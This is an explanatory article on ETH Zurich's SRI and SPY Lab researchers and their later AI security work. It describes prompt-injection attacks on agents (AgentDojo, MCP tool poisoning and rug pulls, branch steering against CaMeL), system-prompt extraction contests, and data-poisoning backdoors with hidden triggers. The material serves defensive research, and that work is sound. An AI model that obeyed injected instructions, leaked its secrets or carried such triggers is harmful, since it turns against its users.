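# Researchers from ETH Zurich's SRI and SPY Labs and Their Later Work in AI Safety and Security

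## The two labs and SRI's first graduates, 2012–2022

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), led by Martin Vechev, and the Secure and Private AI Lab (SPY Lab), led by Florian Tramèr, are research groups in ETH Zurich's computer science department. Both work on AI security, the study of how AI systems behave when someone is trying to make them fail, leak data or act against their user. Some former members have founded companies or become professors. Others have joined frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Here, "alumnus" means anyone who did doctoral, postdoctoral or thesis work in one of the labs and has taken a post elsewhere, even if they haven't finished the degree.

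The SRI Lab is about ten years older than the SPY Lab. Vechev worked at IBM Research in New York from 2007 to 2011 before moving to ETH, according to *Prof. Martin Vechev*, a biography published by INSAIT, the research institute he later founded in Sofia. The earliest items in the SRI Lab's news archive date from 2012. The group was then called the Software Reliability Lab, a name still used in Vechev's profile for PLDI 2016, a programming languages conference. It mainly studied program analysis, in which researchers try to determine, without running a program, everything it could do when run. A 2013 paper, for instance, dealt with race conditions, which are errors that ordinary testing tends to miss because they appear only when events happen in an unlucky order.

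Tramèr became an assistant professor at ETH in 2022. His CV lists a doctorate at Stanford from 2016 to 2021, with a thesis on measuring and improving the security of machine learning, and Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* also lists a year at Google Brain. The SPY Lab describes its approach as adversarial, meaning that it designs "attacks that probe the worst-case performance of a system" to make the system safer. Some attacks come before a model is finished, such as data poisoning, in which the attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model later behaves. Others come after release, and the most important of these concern AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads so that it acts against its user. Companies also attack their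 own systems to find weaknesses before others do, which they call red-teaming.

A proof rules out every failure within its stated range, while a successful attack shows that at least one failure exists. A failed attempt at either shows little, because the proof technique may have been too crude or the attacker too weak. The division between the labs has become less sharp over time. By June 2026 the SRI Lab focused mainly on large language models, studying their security, privacy and evaluation, and certification was one topic among many.

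### Certification

Researchers moved from program analysis to AI through certification. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's answer cannot change for any input within a stated range. For example, suppose an artificial neuron computes ReLU(2x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The system answers "yes" whenever the neuron's output is positive, and measurement error leaves x somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so 2x − y is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. ReLU leaves these positive values unchanged, so the answer is always "yes". This calculation covers every possible pair of x and y, whereas testing could check only some of them.

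In a large network this arithmetic soon becomes imprecise. Suppose a second neuron computes exactly the same thing as the first, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. But an analysis that keeps only the two ranges does not record that both values come from the same x and y, so its result ranges from 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6 to 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. Over many layers such errors accumulate until the final range is too wide to prove anything, even about a robust network.

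Exact methods avoid the looseness but can take far more computation. When a neuron's input could be negative or positive, ReLU could block it or let it through, and an exact proof has to cover both cases. Thirty such neurons can produce more than a billion combinations, and modern networks have far more. Language models add a different difficulty, because it is hard to express "every reasonable way of wording this question" as a range of numbers.

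Gagandeep Singh's doctoral research addressed the first of these problems. In 2019, Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Vechev published DeepPoly, a method that tracks each neuron's numerical range along with simple linear formulas relating it to earlier neurons. With these formulas, the two copies of 2x − y in the subtraction example cancel, and the analysis returns exactly 0. DeepPoly still approximates when a neuron's input can fall on either side of zero, but its bounds are much tighter than those from ranges alone, and it is fast enough for sizeable networks.

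DeepPoly became part of ERAN, the SRI Lab's software for certifying neural networks. According to a press release on Startupticker, a Swiss start-up news service, ERAN was the first system to verify networks with millions of parameters and had the highest score in the first competition for such tools, in July 2020. Singh was a co-recipient of a doctoral dissertation award from SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the computing society ACM. In March 2026 the SRI Lab listed him as an assistant professor at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He is the only one of the early graduates followed here who continued the research in a university career.

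### Code, networks and smart contracts

Most of the others started companies. The SRI Lab counts six ETH-recognised spin-offs. Only two make AI systems safer or more secure: LatticeFlow, and Invariant Labs, which worked on AI agents. DeepCode, LogicStar and NetFabric use AI to improve software or computer networks, and ChainSecurity checks financial programs on blockchains.

DeepCode came out of Veselin Raychev's doctoral work. Raychev joined Vechev's group in 2012, when learning from "big code" was a new idea. The idea was that large public collections of programs contain enough regularity for a statistical model to learn what normal code looks like. One early system, JSNice, made hard-to-read JavaScript clearer. Raychev's dissertation earned an honourable mention in the ACM's Doctoral Dissertation Award. Vechev compared DeepCode to the writing assistant Grammarly in *Building the next generation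 AI systems* (2021), an interview with the European Research Council, which had funded the project with €1.5 million. The tool learned from billions of lines of open-source code how programmers repair defects, then suggested repairs in code it had never seen.

The cybersecurity company Snyk bought DeepCode in 2020, and the product continues as Snyk Code. INSAIT, an institute with close ties to the founders, puts the product's annual recurring revenue at more than $100 million. Raychev went from chief technology officer of DeepCode to head of AI at Snyk, then co-founded LogicStar with Boris Paskalev, DeepCode's former chief executive, and Mark Niklas Müller, a later SRI doctoral graduate. LogicStar develops agents that reproduce and fix software bugs without supervision. Vechev advises the company, and the SRI Lab listed Raychev as its chief architect in March 2026.

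LogicStar sells software maintenance, but its service depends on solving a reliability problem that the lab also studies. In March 2026 the SRI Lab reported that when coding agents were given code that was already correct, they tried to "fix" it more than half of the time. An autonomous repair service has to detect when a program needs no repair. Better ways of doing this would be useful well beyond one company, but they would not make LogicStar an AI safety company in the sense that LatticeFlow is.

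NetFabric, which sells AI-based analysis of computer networks, is further from AI safety and security. Benjamin Bichsel, its chief executive in March 2026, founded the company with Tobias Bühler, its chief technology officer. Bichsel wrote an award-winning dissertation on programming languages for quantum computers.

Petar Tsankov's first company, ChainSecurity, applied program analysis to smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and move money according to their own rules. Mistakes in them can be expensive and hard to reverse, so proving them correct is more attractive than it is for most software. In 2017 the lab released Securify, a system that checks such contracts automatically. ChainSecurity later found a serious flaw in a planned upgrade of Ethereum, the blockchain that many of these contracts run on. The accounting firm PwC bought the company in 2020. ChainSecurity's clients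 now include central banks and decentralised finance projects. Dimitar Dimitrov, another SRI graduate, was its chief research officer in March 2026.

### LatticeFlow and COMPL-AI

In the same year Tsankov turned to AI, founding LatticeFlow with Vechev, fellow ETH professor Andreas Krause, and Pavol Bielik, who had just completed his doctorate at SRI. In July 2026 Tsankov was still chief executive of the company, now called LatticeFlow AI, and Bielik was still its chief technology officer.

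Six months after its incorporation the company raised $2.8 million, and Startupticker named Swiss Federal Railways and the US Army among the first users. The railways wanted to monitor their infrastructure automatically, and a vision model that works in good light but fails in fog is of limited use for that. The company raised another $12 million in 2022. LatticeFlow AI's *LatticeFlow secures $12 million in venture capital funding* describes a product that finds and repairs faults in the data and models of computer vision systems. This product was already quite different from ERAN, which produces proofs about tiny changes to one picture. A customer with a faulty image classifier usually needs to know which pictures it gets wrong and why, which such proofs do not show.

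Language models then changed the market, and the founders had not expected them to improve so much. In the 2021 interview, Vechev called his group's combination of symbolic search and statistical learning "significantly superior" to anything GPT-3's approach could achieve, then or later. In 2024, his lab and LatticeFlow were testing GPT-3's successors for compliance with European law.

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets obligations in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but does not specify how to measure it. In Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*, Tsankov argued that the law's success would depend largely on concrete technical requirements and tests. COMPL-AI, a joint project of ETH, INSAIT and LatticeFlow, attempts to supply them for language models. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) began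 with six ethical principles in the Act, from human oversight to social and environmental well-being. They gathered the relevant articles under each principle, restated them as properties that researchers already study in language models, and matched each property with existing or new benchmarks. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1. Because the Act does not rank one requirement above another, the framework uses simple averages to combine these into a score for each of the five principles that yielded tests.

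A few of these chains, with the range of scores among the twelve models in the first evaluation, look like this:

| What the Act demands | Technical requirement | Test | Scores in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems must resist errors and inconsistencies | Robustness and predictability | Exam questions with misspellings, dialect or new wording; checks for self-contradiction | 0.53 to 0.90 |
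| Outsiders must not be able to alter a system's use or output | Cyberattack resilience | Hand-written prompts that try to hijack the task or extract secret instructions; 14 rule-following scenarios | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| People must know that they are dealing with an AI | Disclosure of AI presence | 74 yes/no questions, some misleading, in which the model must deny being human | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| Providers must examine discriminatory effects | Fairness | Whether estimates of income depend on sex; whether recommendations differ between groups | 0.37 to 0.63 |
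| Synthetic text must carry a machine-readable mark | Traceability | Detection of a watermark, before and after paraphrasing | 0 for every model |

Some requirements were hard to turn into tests. The suite has no test for the first principle, human oversight, because that principle concerns how people deploy a system and the suite examines only the model. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool for measuring explainability. For interpretability, they fell back on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Calibration is useful to know but covers only a small part of what interpretability means.

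The evaluation covered twelve models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and is now a historical record. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and the smallest models had the lowest, 0.72. This narrow range is misleading because all twelve models scored nearly full marks on privacy and on toxic content, which raised every average. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.72 overall but only 0.40 for technical robustness and safety. The perfect privacy scores were also suspect. Without access to the training data, the testers could only guess which personal details or books a model might have memorised, and Guldimann and colleagues judged these benchmarks largely ineffective. A more reliable finding was that models good at general knowledge and coding did not necessarily do well on the other properties. Qwen1.5-72B did well on capabilities but had the lowest fairness score.

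None of the models fully met the Act's requirements as the team read them, mainly because providers did not disclose enough about their training data and methods. The framework has no official standing, and a score of 0.8 cannot establish that a model complies because no legal standard sets a pass mark. INSAIT (2024) reported at the launch that a European Commission spokesperson nonetheless welcomed the framework as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements. LatticeFlow and INSAIT later examined smaller, distilled versions of DeepSeek's models, and INSAIT announced "significant compliance gaps". That wording is stronger than the framework's developers allow, at least until regulators define compliance in numbers.

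In March 2026, *COMPL-AI*, the benchmark suite from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, was in the middle of a rebuild. Its public code repository lists harder tests, including real software repairs and an honesty benchmark, because several of the old ones had become too easy for frontier models. The new version runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and grades written answers where the old one often used the probabilities a model assigned to multiple-choice options. Old and new scores are therefore not comparable, even on a benchmark with the same name. The team also plans to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The list of active tests includes none for privacy, copyright or watermarking, where the first version had produced identical or nearly identical scores for every model.

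LatticeFlow AI now sells this kind of assessment. In May 2025 it launched a service that evaluates language models for bias, vulnerability to malicious prompts and regulatory compliance, drawing on its experience with COMPL-AI. In January 2026 it bought AI Sonar, a Dublin company whose software finds the AI systems in use inside an organisation. Tsankov said in the company's announcement that "AI governance cannot work without visibility". A bank, for example, cannot test a model it does not know its staff are using. By June the company had also announced a partnership with the software company SAP and a blueprint for governing AI agents in line with the expectations of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator.

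The value of this work for AI safety depends on the quality of the tests, and LatticeFlow's tests lack a guarantee that its founders' earlier research provided. ERAN's certificates held for every input in a given range, even if the range was small. A benchmark covers only the questions on its list, so a model can pass it and still fail on a question outside it. But nobody has a practical way to certify that a frontier language model meets a requirement such as fairness, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect test is often to take the provider's word. The company has continued to add tests, and in September 2026 it released a benchmark for political bias. LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) presents it as the first independent framework of its kind.

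## Securing AI agents: Invariant Labs and the AI Sequrity Company, 2023–2026

An agent with access to an inbox or a bank account can do much more damage when it fails than a language model that only answers questions. Someone other than the user can cause the failure by placing a prompt injection in an incoming email, a web page or a shared file. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and data as one stretch of text, with no formal way to tell them apart.

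### AgentDojo

Researchers from both ETH labs took up this problem together in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024), which simulates a workplace where an agent does routine jobs while an attacker tries to hijack it. Edoardo Debenedetti and Jie Zhang worked with Tramèr in the SPY Lab. Mislav Balunović, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer came from the SRI Lab and already listed a second affiliation, a new company called Invariant Labs.

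AgentDojo has four environments, each with its own tools and invented data. The team wrote ordinary tasks for a user and goals for an attacker, then paired every task with every goal in the same environment to get the security tests:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security tests | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Obtain a security code from the user's inbox |
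| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Transfer as much money as possible to the attacker |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

The benchmark has three measures. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when not under attack. Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the other two measures. Ordinary code checks each outcome, for example whether money has left the account. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge, but an injection that works on the agent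 might also work on the judge.

In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 78% of the ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded in 34% of the tests. GPT-4o completed 69%, with an attack success rate of 48%. The weakest model, Command-R+, completed only 25% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded about 1% of the time. It often wasn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions, so the low rate does not show that it was secure. Claude 3 Opus was an exception to the pattern of more capable models being more vulnerable, as it completed 67% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 11%.

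The attack behind these numbers used hidden text written to look like an important message from the user, asking the agent to do one other thing first. This worked about half the time against GPT-4o, while a blunt order to ignore previous instructions worked in fewer than 6% of tests. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the agent read there. The agent never fully carried out one of the attacker's goals in the travel environment, which required it to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, because it often managed only one of these.

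In the most effective defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, the model chose which tools the task needed before reading any outside data, and the system switched off the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, would lose the tool for sending them. The defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but it cannot help when the user's task and the attacker's goal need the same tools, which was true of 17% of the tests. A separate detector, trained to recognise injections, raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

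AgentDojo won first prize in the SafeBench competition, according to Debenedetti's homepage, and researchers still use it. It has grown to more than 900 pairs of task and goal, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Newer models complete more of the tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers three of AgentDojo's four environments and tests each model under a range of defences. In one configuration, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of the ordinary tasks, and one set of attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini completed 77.2% in one configuration and 84.2% in another, with success rates of 6.9% and 3.6% for the same set of attacks. Even a 3.6% rate would be a serious problem for a bank. Both models are small and cheap, and their scores can't be compared directly with those from 2024 because of the defences.

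A low score on AgentDojo can also mean that a defence happens to block the benchmark's own attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and made it easy to add new ones. The tasks are a harder limitation, because in most of them the agent has no good reason to follow instructions it finds in data. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks, such as shopping and work on GitHub, and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores all instructions in data will do badly on it.

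### Invariant Labs

Invariant Labs became an official ETH spin-off in August 2024, as Fischer (2024) announced in *ETH Spin-Off*. Its team had already built LMQL, a programming language for controlling language models. The company sold developers tools for monitoring their agents and blocking certain actions. Its main product, Guardrails, sits between an agent and the model and tools it uses, and applies rules that depend on context. For instance, a developer could let an agent read web pages and send email, but forbid it from emailing an outsider once it has read a page from an unknown site.

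The company became best known for its 2025 warnings about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and how to use it, which the model reads in full but the user may never look at. In "tool poisoning", a tool's developer hides instructions in the description, and the agent may obey them even if it never uses the tool. In an "MCP rug pull", the developer changes a harmless tool after the user has approved it. Snyk (2025) credits Invariant with discovering and naming both attacks. Invariant also built a scanner that checks the servers supplying the tools for such problems.

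Snyk, which had bought DeepCode five years earlier, announced its purchase of Invariant on 24 June 2025. Neither company disclosed the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Snyk wanted the team for Snyk Labs, its new research arm, and the tools for a platform it sells to companies developing software with AI. Fischer, then Invariant's chief executive, said agents "demand greater oversight and stronger security guarantees than traditional approaches".

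In September 2025, three months after the sale, Invariant Labs' team page still listed Fischer as chief executive and Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer, and did not include Balunović. As of March 2026, the SRI Lab's list of former members gives Balunović as chief technology officer. Neither page gives dates of service, so Beurer-Kellner and Balunović may have held the post one after the other. Snyk named professors Vechev and Tramèr among the people leading Invariant, but the company's page called them advisors.

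### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Guardrails monitors an existing agent. Another approach is to design the agent so that hidden instructions have no tools to take control of. Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design with two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside data. A quarantined model processes the outside data but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a label such as "email summary 1", which it can use to have the system display the summary without reading it.

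Two years later, researchers from Invariant, ETH, IBM, Google, Swisscom and elsewhere turned this idea into a catalogue, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025). They started from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They doubted that general-purpose agents could meet this standard with current language models, and asked what more limited agents could do safely. Fischer, Debenedetti and Tramèr also co-wrote the paper.

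The strictest of their six patterns lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. This suits a customer service chatbot that only has to find the right settings page. The second pattern is looser and has the model commit to a list of actions before it reads any data. The third is Willison's two-model design. The fourth is a simpler, related design in which a separate model reads each document and may return only a narrow answer. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, each of these models answers yes or no for one file. A malicious file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent email other files to a stranger. The fifth pattern has the model write a complete program in advance. The sixth removes the user's prompt from the model's context once it is no longer needed, in case the user has pasted in something malicious.

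Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten kinds of application and found gaps in many of the designs. For example, even if a file-organising assistant commits in advance to one command for finding files and another for moving them, an injection could still make it find confidential documents and move them to a public folder. In an email assistant, a plan fixes the order of the actions but not their contents. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's message, hidden text in that message could get the assistant to look up sensitive information and encode it in the reply using invisible characters, which even a user who checks every email before sending it might miss.

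### CaMeL

CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") is the best-known example of the pattern in which the model first writes a program. Debenedetti, who had been a student researcher at Google, developed it with Ilia Shumailov, then at Google DeepMind, and eight others, including Tramèr. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, appeared in 2025, and an IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning accepted it for 2026.

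The system adds an interpreter to Willison's two models. The interpreter is conventional software that runs the program line by line and records where every value came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and mentions that the notes contain Bob's address. An attacker has replaced the address in the notes with another.

1. The privileged model, which has seen only the user's request, writes a short program. It will find the notes, extract the name of the document and Bob's address, fetch the document and email it to that address.
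2. The interpreter fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted, because other people can edit them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an address. The attacker has fooled it, so the address is the wrong one. The interpreter labels both values as untrusted too, since they came from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document and labels it with the people who may read it.
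5. Before sending anything, the interpreter consults a policy. In this case, email may go only to recipients the user already trusts. The address is unknown, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

An ordinary agent would probably have sent the document to the attacker. If the notes had also contained an order to forward the whole inbox, it might have done that too. Willison's original design would have prevented only the second attack, because the privileged model never reads the notes. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that he had not known of this flaw. He called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he particularly liked that it did not rely on more AI to detect attacks. CaMeL might also improve privacy. Reading data is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model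 could run on the user's own device, and the larger model's provider would never see the emails.

This kind of tracking is close to the program analysis that the SRI Lab began with. Once the task is written as a program, software can determine where data may go without interpreting the text. However, no member of the SRI Lab co-wrote the paper.

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests largely support this claim as it applies to attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which compares several defences, reports that none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But an agent using CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the agent choose each step as it goes. The testers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their own set-up, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

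The quality of the planner also strongly affects how many tasks an agent completes. In *AutoDojo*, an agent using CaMeL completed 26% of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with GPT-5.4-mini. Attacks succeeded in none of the tests with the older model and in 1.8% with the newer one. CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the policy forbids, so the successful attacks need not contradict it. Better planners should further reduce the loss of completed tasks, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* still found a substantial loss in October 2026. That study also extended CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, with modest additional overhead.

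Some of these drawbacks come from the design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a client's email requests, the privileged model cannot write the program, because the steps are in a text it isn't allowed to read. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If a policy is too strict, the agent keeps asking for permission, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them. In the example, the interpreter would also have stopped for Bob's real address if the user had never written to him before.

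The guarantee also does not cover whether the quarantined model's reports are true. Debenedetti and colleagues had raised this problem in 2024 with the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains a hidden instruction to recommend that hotel. The agent takes no forbidden action and sends nothing to a stranger, but the user still gets bad advice.

### The AI Sequrity Company

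By October 2025 Shumailov had left Google DeepMind and said on his homepage that he was building a company to secure AI. The team at this company, the AI Sequrity Company, also included Yiren Zhao, an assistant professor at Imperial College London. In March 2026 Debenedetti listed himself as a research scientist at the company while finishing his doctorate in the SPY Lab. The company advertised a product that developers could add to an existing application with a few lines of code and run on their own machines, so that the rules would not depend on the model's provider.

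Its main published research applied CaMeL to agents that use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents' actions are difficult to plan because a click, unlike a command to send an email, can do different things depending on what is under the pointer, such as logging the user in or deleting a file. Such agents normally look at the screen again after every step, but CaMeL does not allow the planner to do this.

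In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write down in advance what to do in each situation that might come up. At each step, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers a question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan went unused. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the best closed models kept up to 57% of their normal performance. Some small open models improved by up to 19%, apparently because the detailed plans helped them.

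The attacker can no longer add a step to the plan but can still influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan tells the agent to deal with cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and arrives at the attacker's website without departing from the plan. CaMeL's policies are little help because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. As defenses, the team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen. Both are probabilistic, and the researchers designed attacks to expose the weaknesses of each.

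The company did not last long. A copy of Sequrity's website stored in June 2026 has a notice that the company "is winding down". The notice gives no reason, so it is poor evidence of whether customers wanted this kind of protection. The work on computer use remains available because the team released its code.

### Guarantees or monitoring

Willison argues for structural defences on the grounds that in security "99% is a failing grade". If an attacker sends 100 different injections and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past a detector, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attackers can do better by studying what gets through and adjusting. With CaMeL, if the policy rules out the attacker's goal, further attempts do not help, however persuasive the text.

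The case for scanning and runtime rules is mostly practical. Companies already have agents, often general-purpose ones, and few will rebuild them around a system that may complete half as many tasks. Invariant's tools could be added without a redesign, and they also record what an agent did, which helps after something has gone wrong. They also address the danger of poisoned tools, which CaMeL largely assumes is absent. CaMeL's planner has to trust tool descriptions because it needs to know what the tools do before it can write a program. A poisoned description could therefore bring the attacker's text to the one model that CaMeL is supposed to protect, so it makes sense to scan descriptions beforehand.

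The two approaches also overlap. Much like CaMeL's policies, a rule against emailing outsiders after reading an unknown web page works even if the model has been fooled, and it doesn't require guessing whether the page is malicious. The main difference is that the rule blocks every such email, including harmless ones, whereas CaMeL can let a message through if nothing in it came from the page. Fischer and Beurer-Kellner, whose company offered scanning and runtime rules, co-wrote the design patterns paper in the same month that they sold the company. The paper recommends combining the patterns with ordinary precautions, such as running an agent's code in isolation and asking the user before sensitive actions.

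## Javier Rando and Daniel Paleka: joint work at ETH and what followed, 2022–2026

Javier Rando and Daniel Paleka, doctoral students alongside Debenedetti in the SPY Lab, began publishing with Tramèr in 2022. Their early joint work tested protections that others had built.

They started with the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Its developers had published the filter's code without explaining what it was supposed to block. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and three colleagues worked out that the filter checked for sexual content but not for violence or gore. A company building a product on Stable Diffusion could easily have assumed that it covered both. The paper won a best-paper award at a workshop on machine learning safety, according to Rando's homepage.

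In 2024 the two joined Debenedetti in running a capture-the-flag contest at SaTML, the conference that later accepted the CaMeL paper. Teams first built defences to stop a language model from revealing the "flag", a secret string in its instructions, then attacked other teams' defences. Attackers got past every defence at least once, and the organisers released more than 137,000 of the conversations. Because an attacker needs to succeed only once, it is safest not to give a model any secret that its users must not learn.

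### Rando's route to Anthropic

Rando came to ETH for a master's degree in 2021, having already co-founded a company. His *CV* from April 2024 lists him as chief technology officer of EXPAI, a Spanish start-up for explaining AI predictions, from 2020 to 2023. He spent part of that period at New York University studying truthfulness in language models. Open Philanthropy, an American funder of AI safety research, helped pay for his master's degree and later gave $25,000 for a contest he organised at SaTML. He began his doctorate in 2023 with Tramèr and Mrinmaya Sachan as advisers.

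Rando worked for three large AI developers before finishing his ETH doctorate. He became a contractor in OpenAI's red-teaming network in January 2024 and interned on Meta's safety and trust team for generative AI that summer. By October 2025 he was publishing as a member of Anthropic. According to an April 2026 copy of his homepage, he was a safety researcher there and was still completing the doctorate.

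Much of Rando's research at ETH found weaknesses in proposed protections. One paper concluded that artists cannot rely on tools that slightly alter their pictures to stop image generators from imitating their style. Another tested "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. His stated concerns go beyond security. In *Javier Rando*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his time as a doctoral student, he warned of people "gradually disempowering ourselves by relying too heavily on AI systems".

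### Data poisoning

Rando's longest-running line of research concerns data poisoning, which began as a master's project with Tramèr. Developers commonly train a language model to be helpful and harmless by asking people to compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr considered what would happen if one of the people comparing answers were an attacker.

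The attacker adds a secret trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to favour harmful answers when the trigger is present, and the language model trained with it still refuses harmful requests without the trigger but complies with those that contain it. This backdoor is "universal" because it works for requests that were not in the poisoned data. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss it because the testers do not know the trigger. In 2024, Rando helped organise another SaTML contest, in which participants tried to find such triggers in backdoored models.

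At Meta, Rando worked on poisoning at the earlier stage of pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. He chose this stage because an attacker can publish a web page far more easily than get a job rating answers for an AI company. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), he, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the usual safety training. The exception was the attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

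For a large model, 0.1% of the training data is a great deal of text. If a model trains on 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read), the attacker has to supply 260 million of them, or some 155,000 documents at about 1,700 tokens each. If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, each larger generation of models is harder to poison, because developers train larger models on more text.

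Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for the attacks they tried. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and the authors' other affiliations included Oxford and ETH. Rando designed and ran the main experiments with advice from Anthropic colleagues Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls it the largest study of data poisoning to date.

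The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write normally until they saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. The team also varied the amount of clean data and ran every set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

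The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of all training data, this was:

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The smallest model was the least affected by 250 documents, even though its training data diluted the poison least. With 500 documents, the effect was similar at all four sizes.

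Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects roughly cancel out. A larger model sees more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The attacker probably also benefits because ordinary documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so the model sees little that conflicts with the poisoned ones.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. The team trained a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, varying the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in training. The team also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples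 had little effect on the attack's success.

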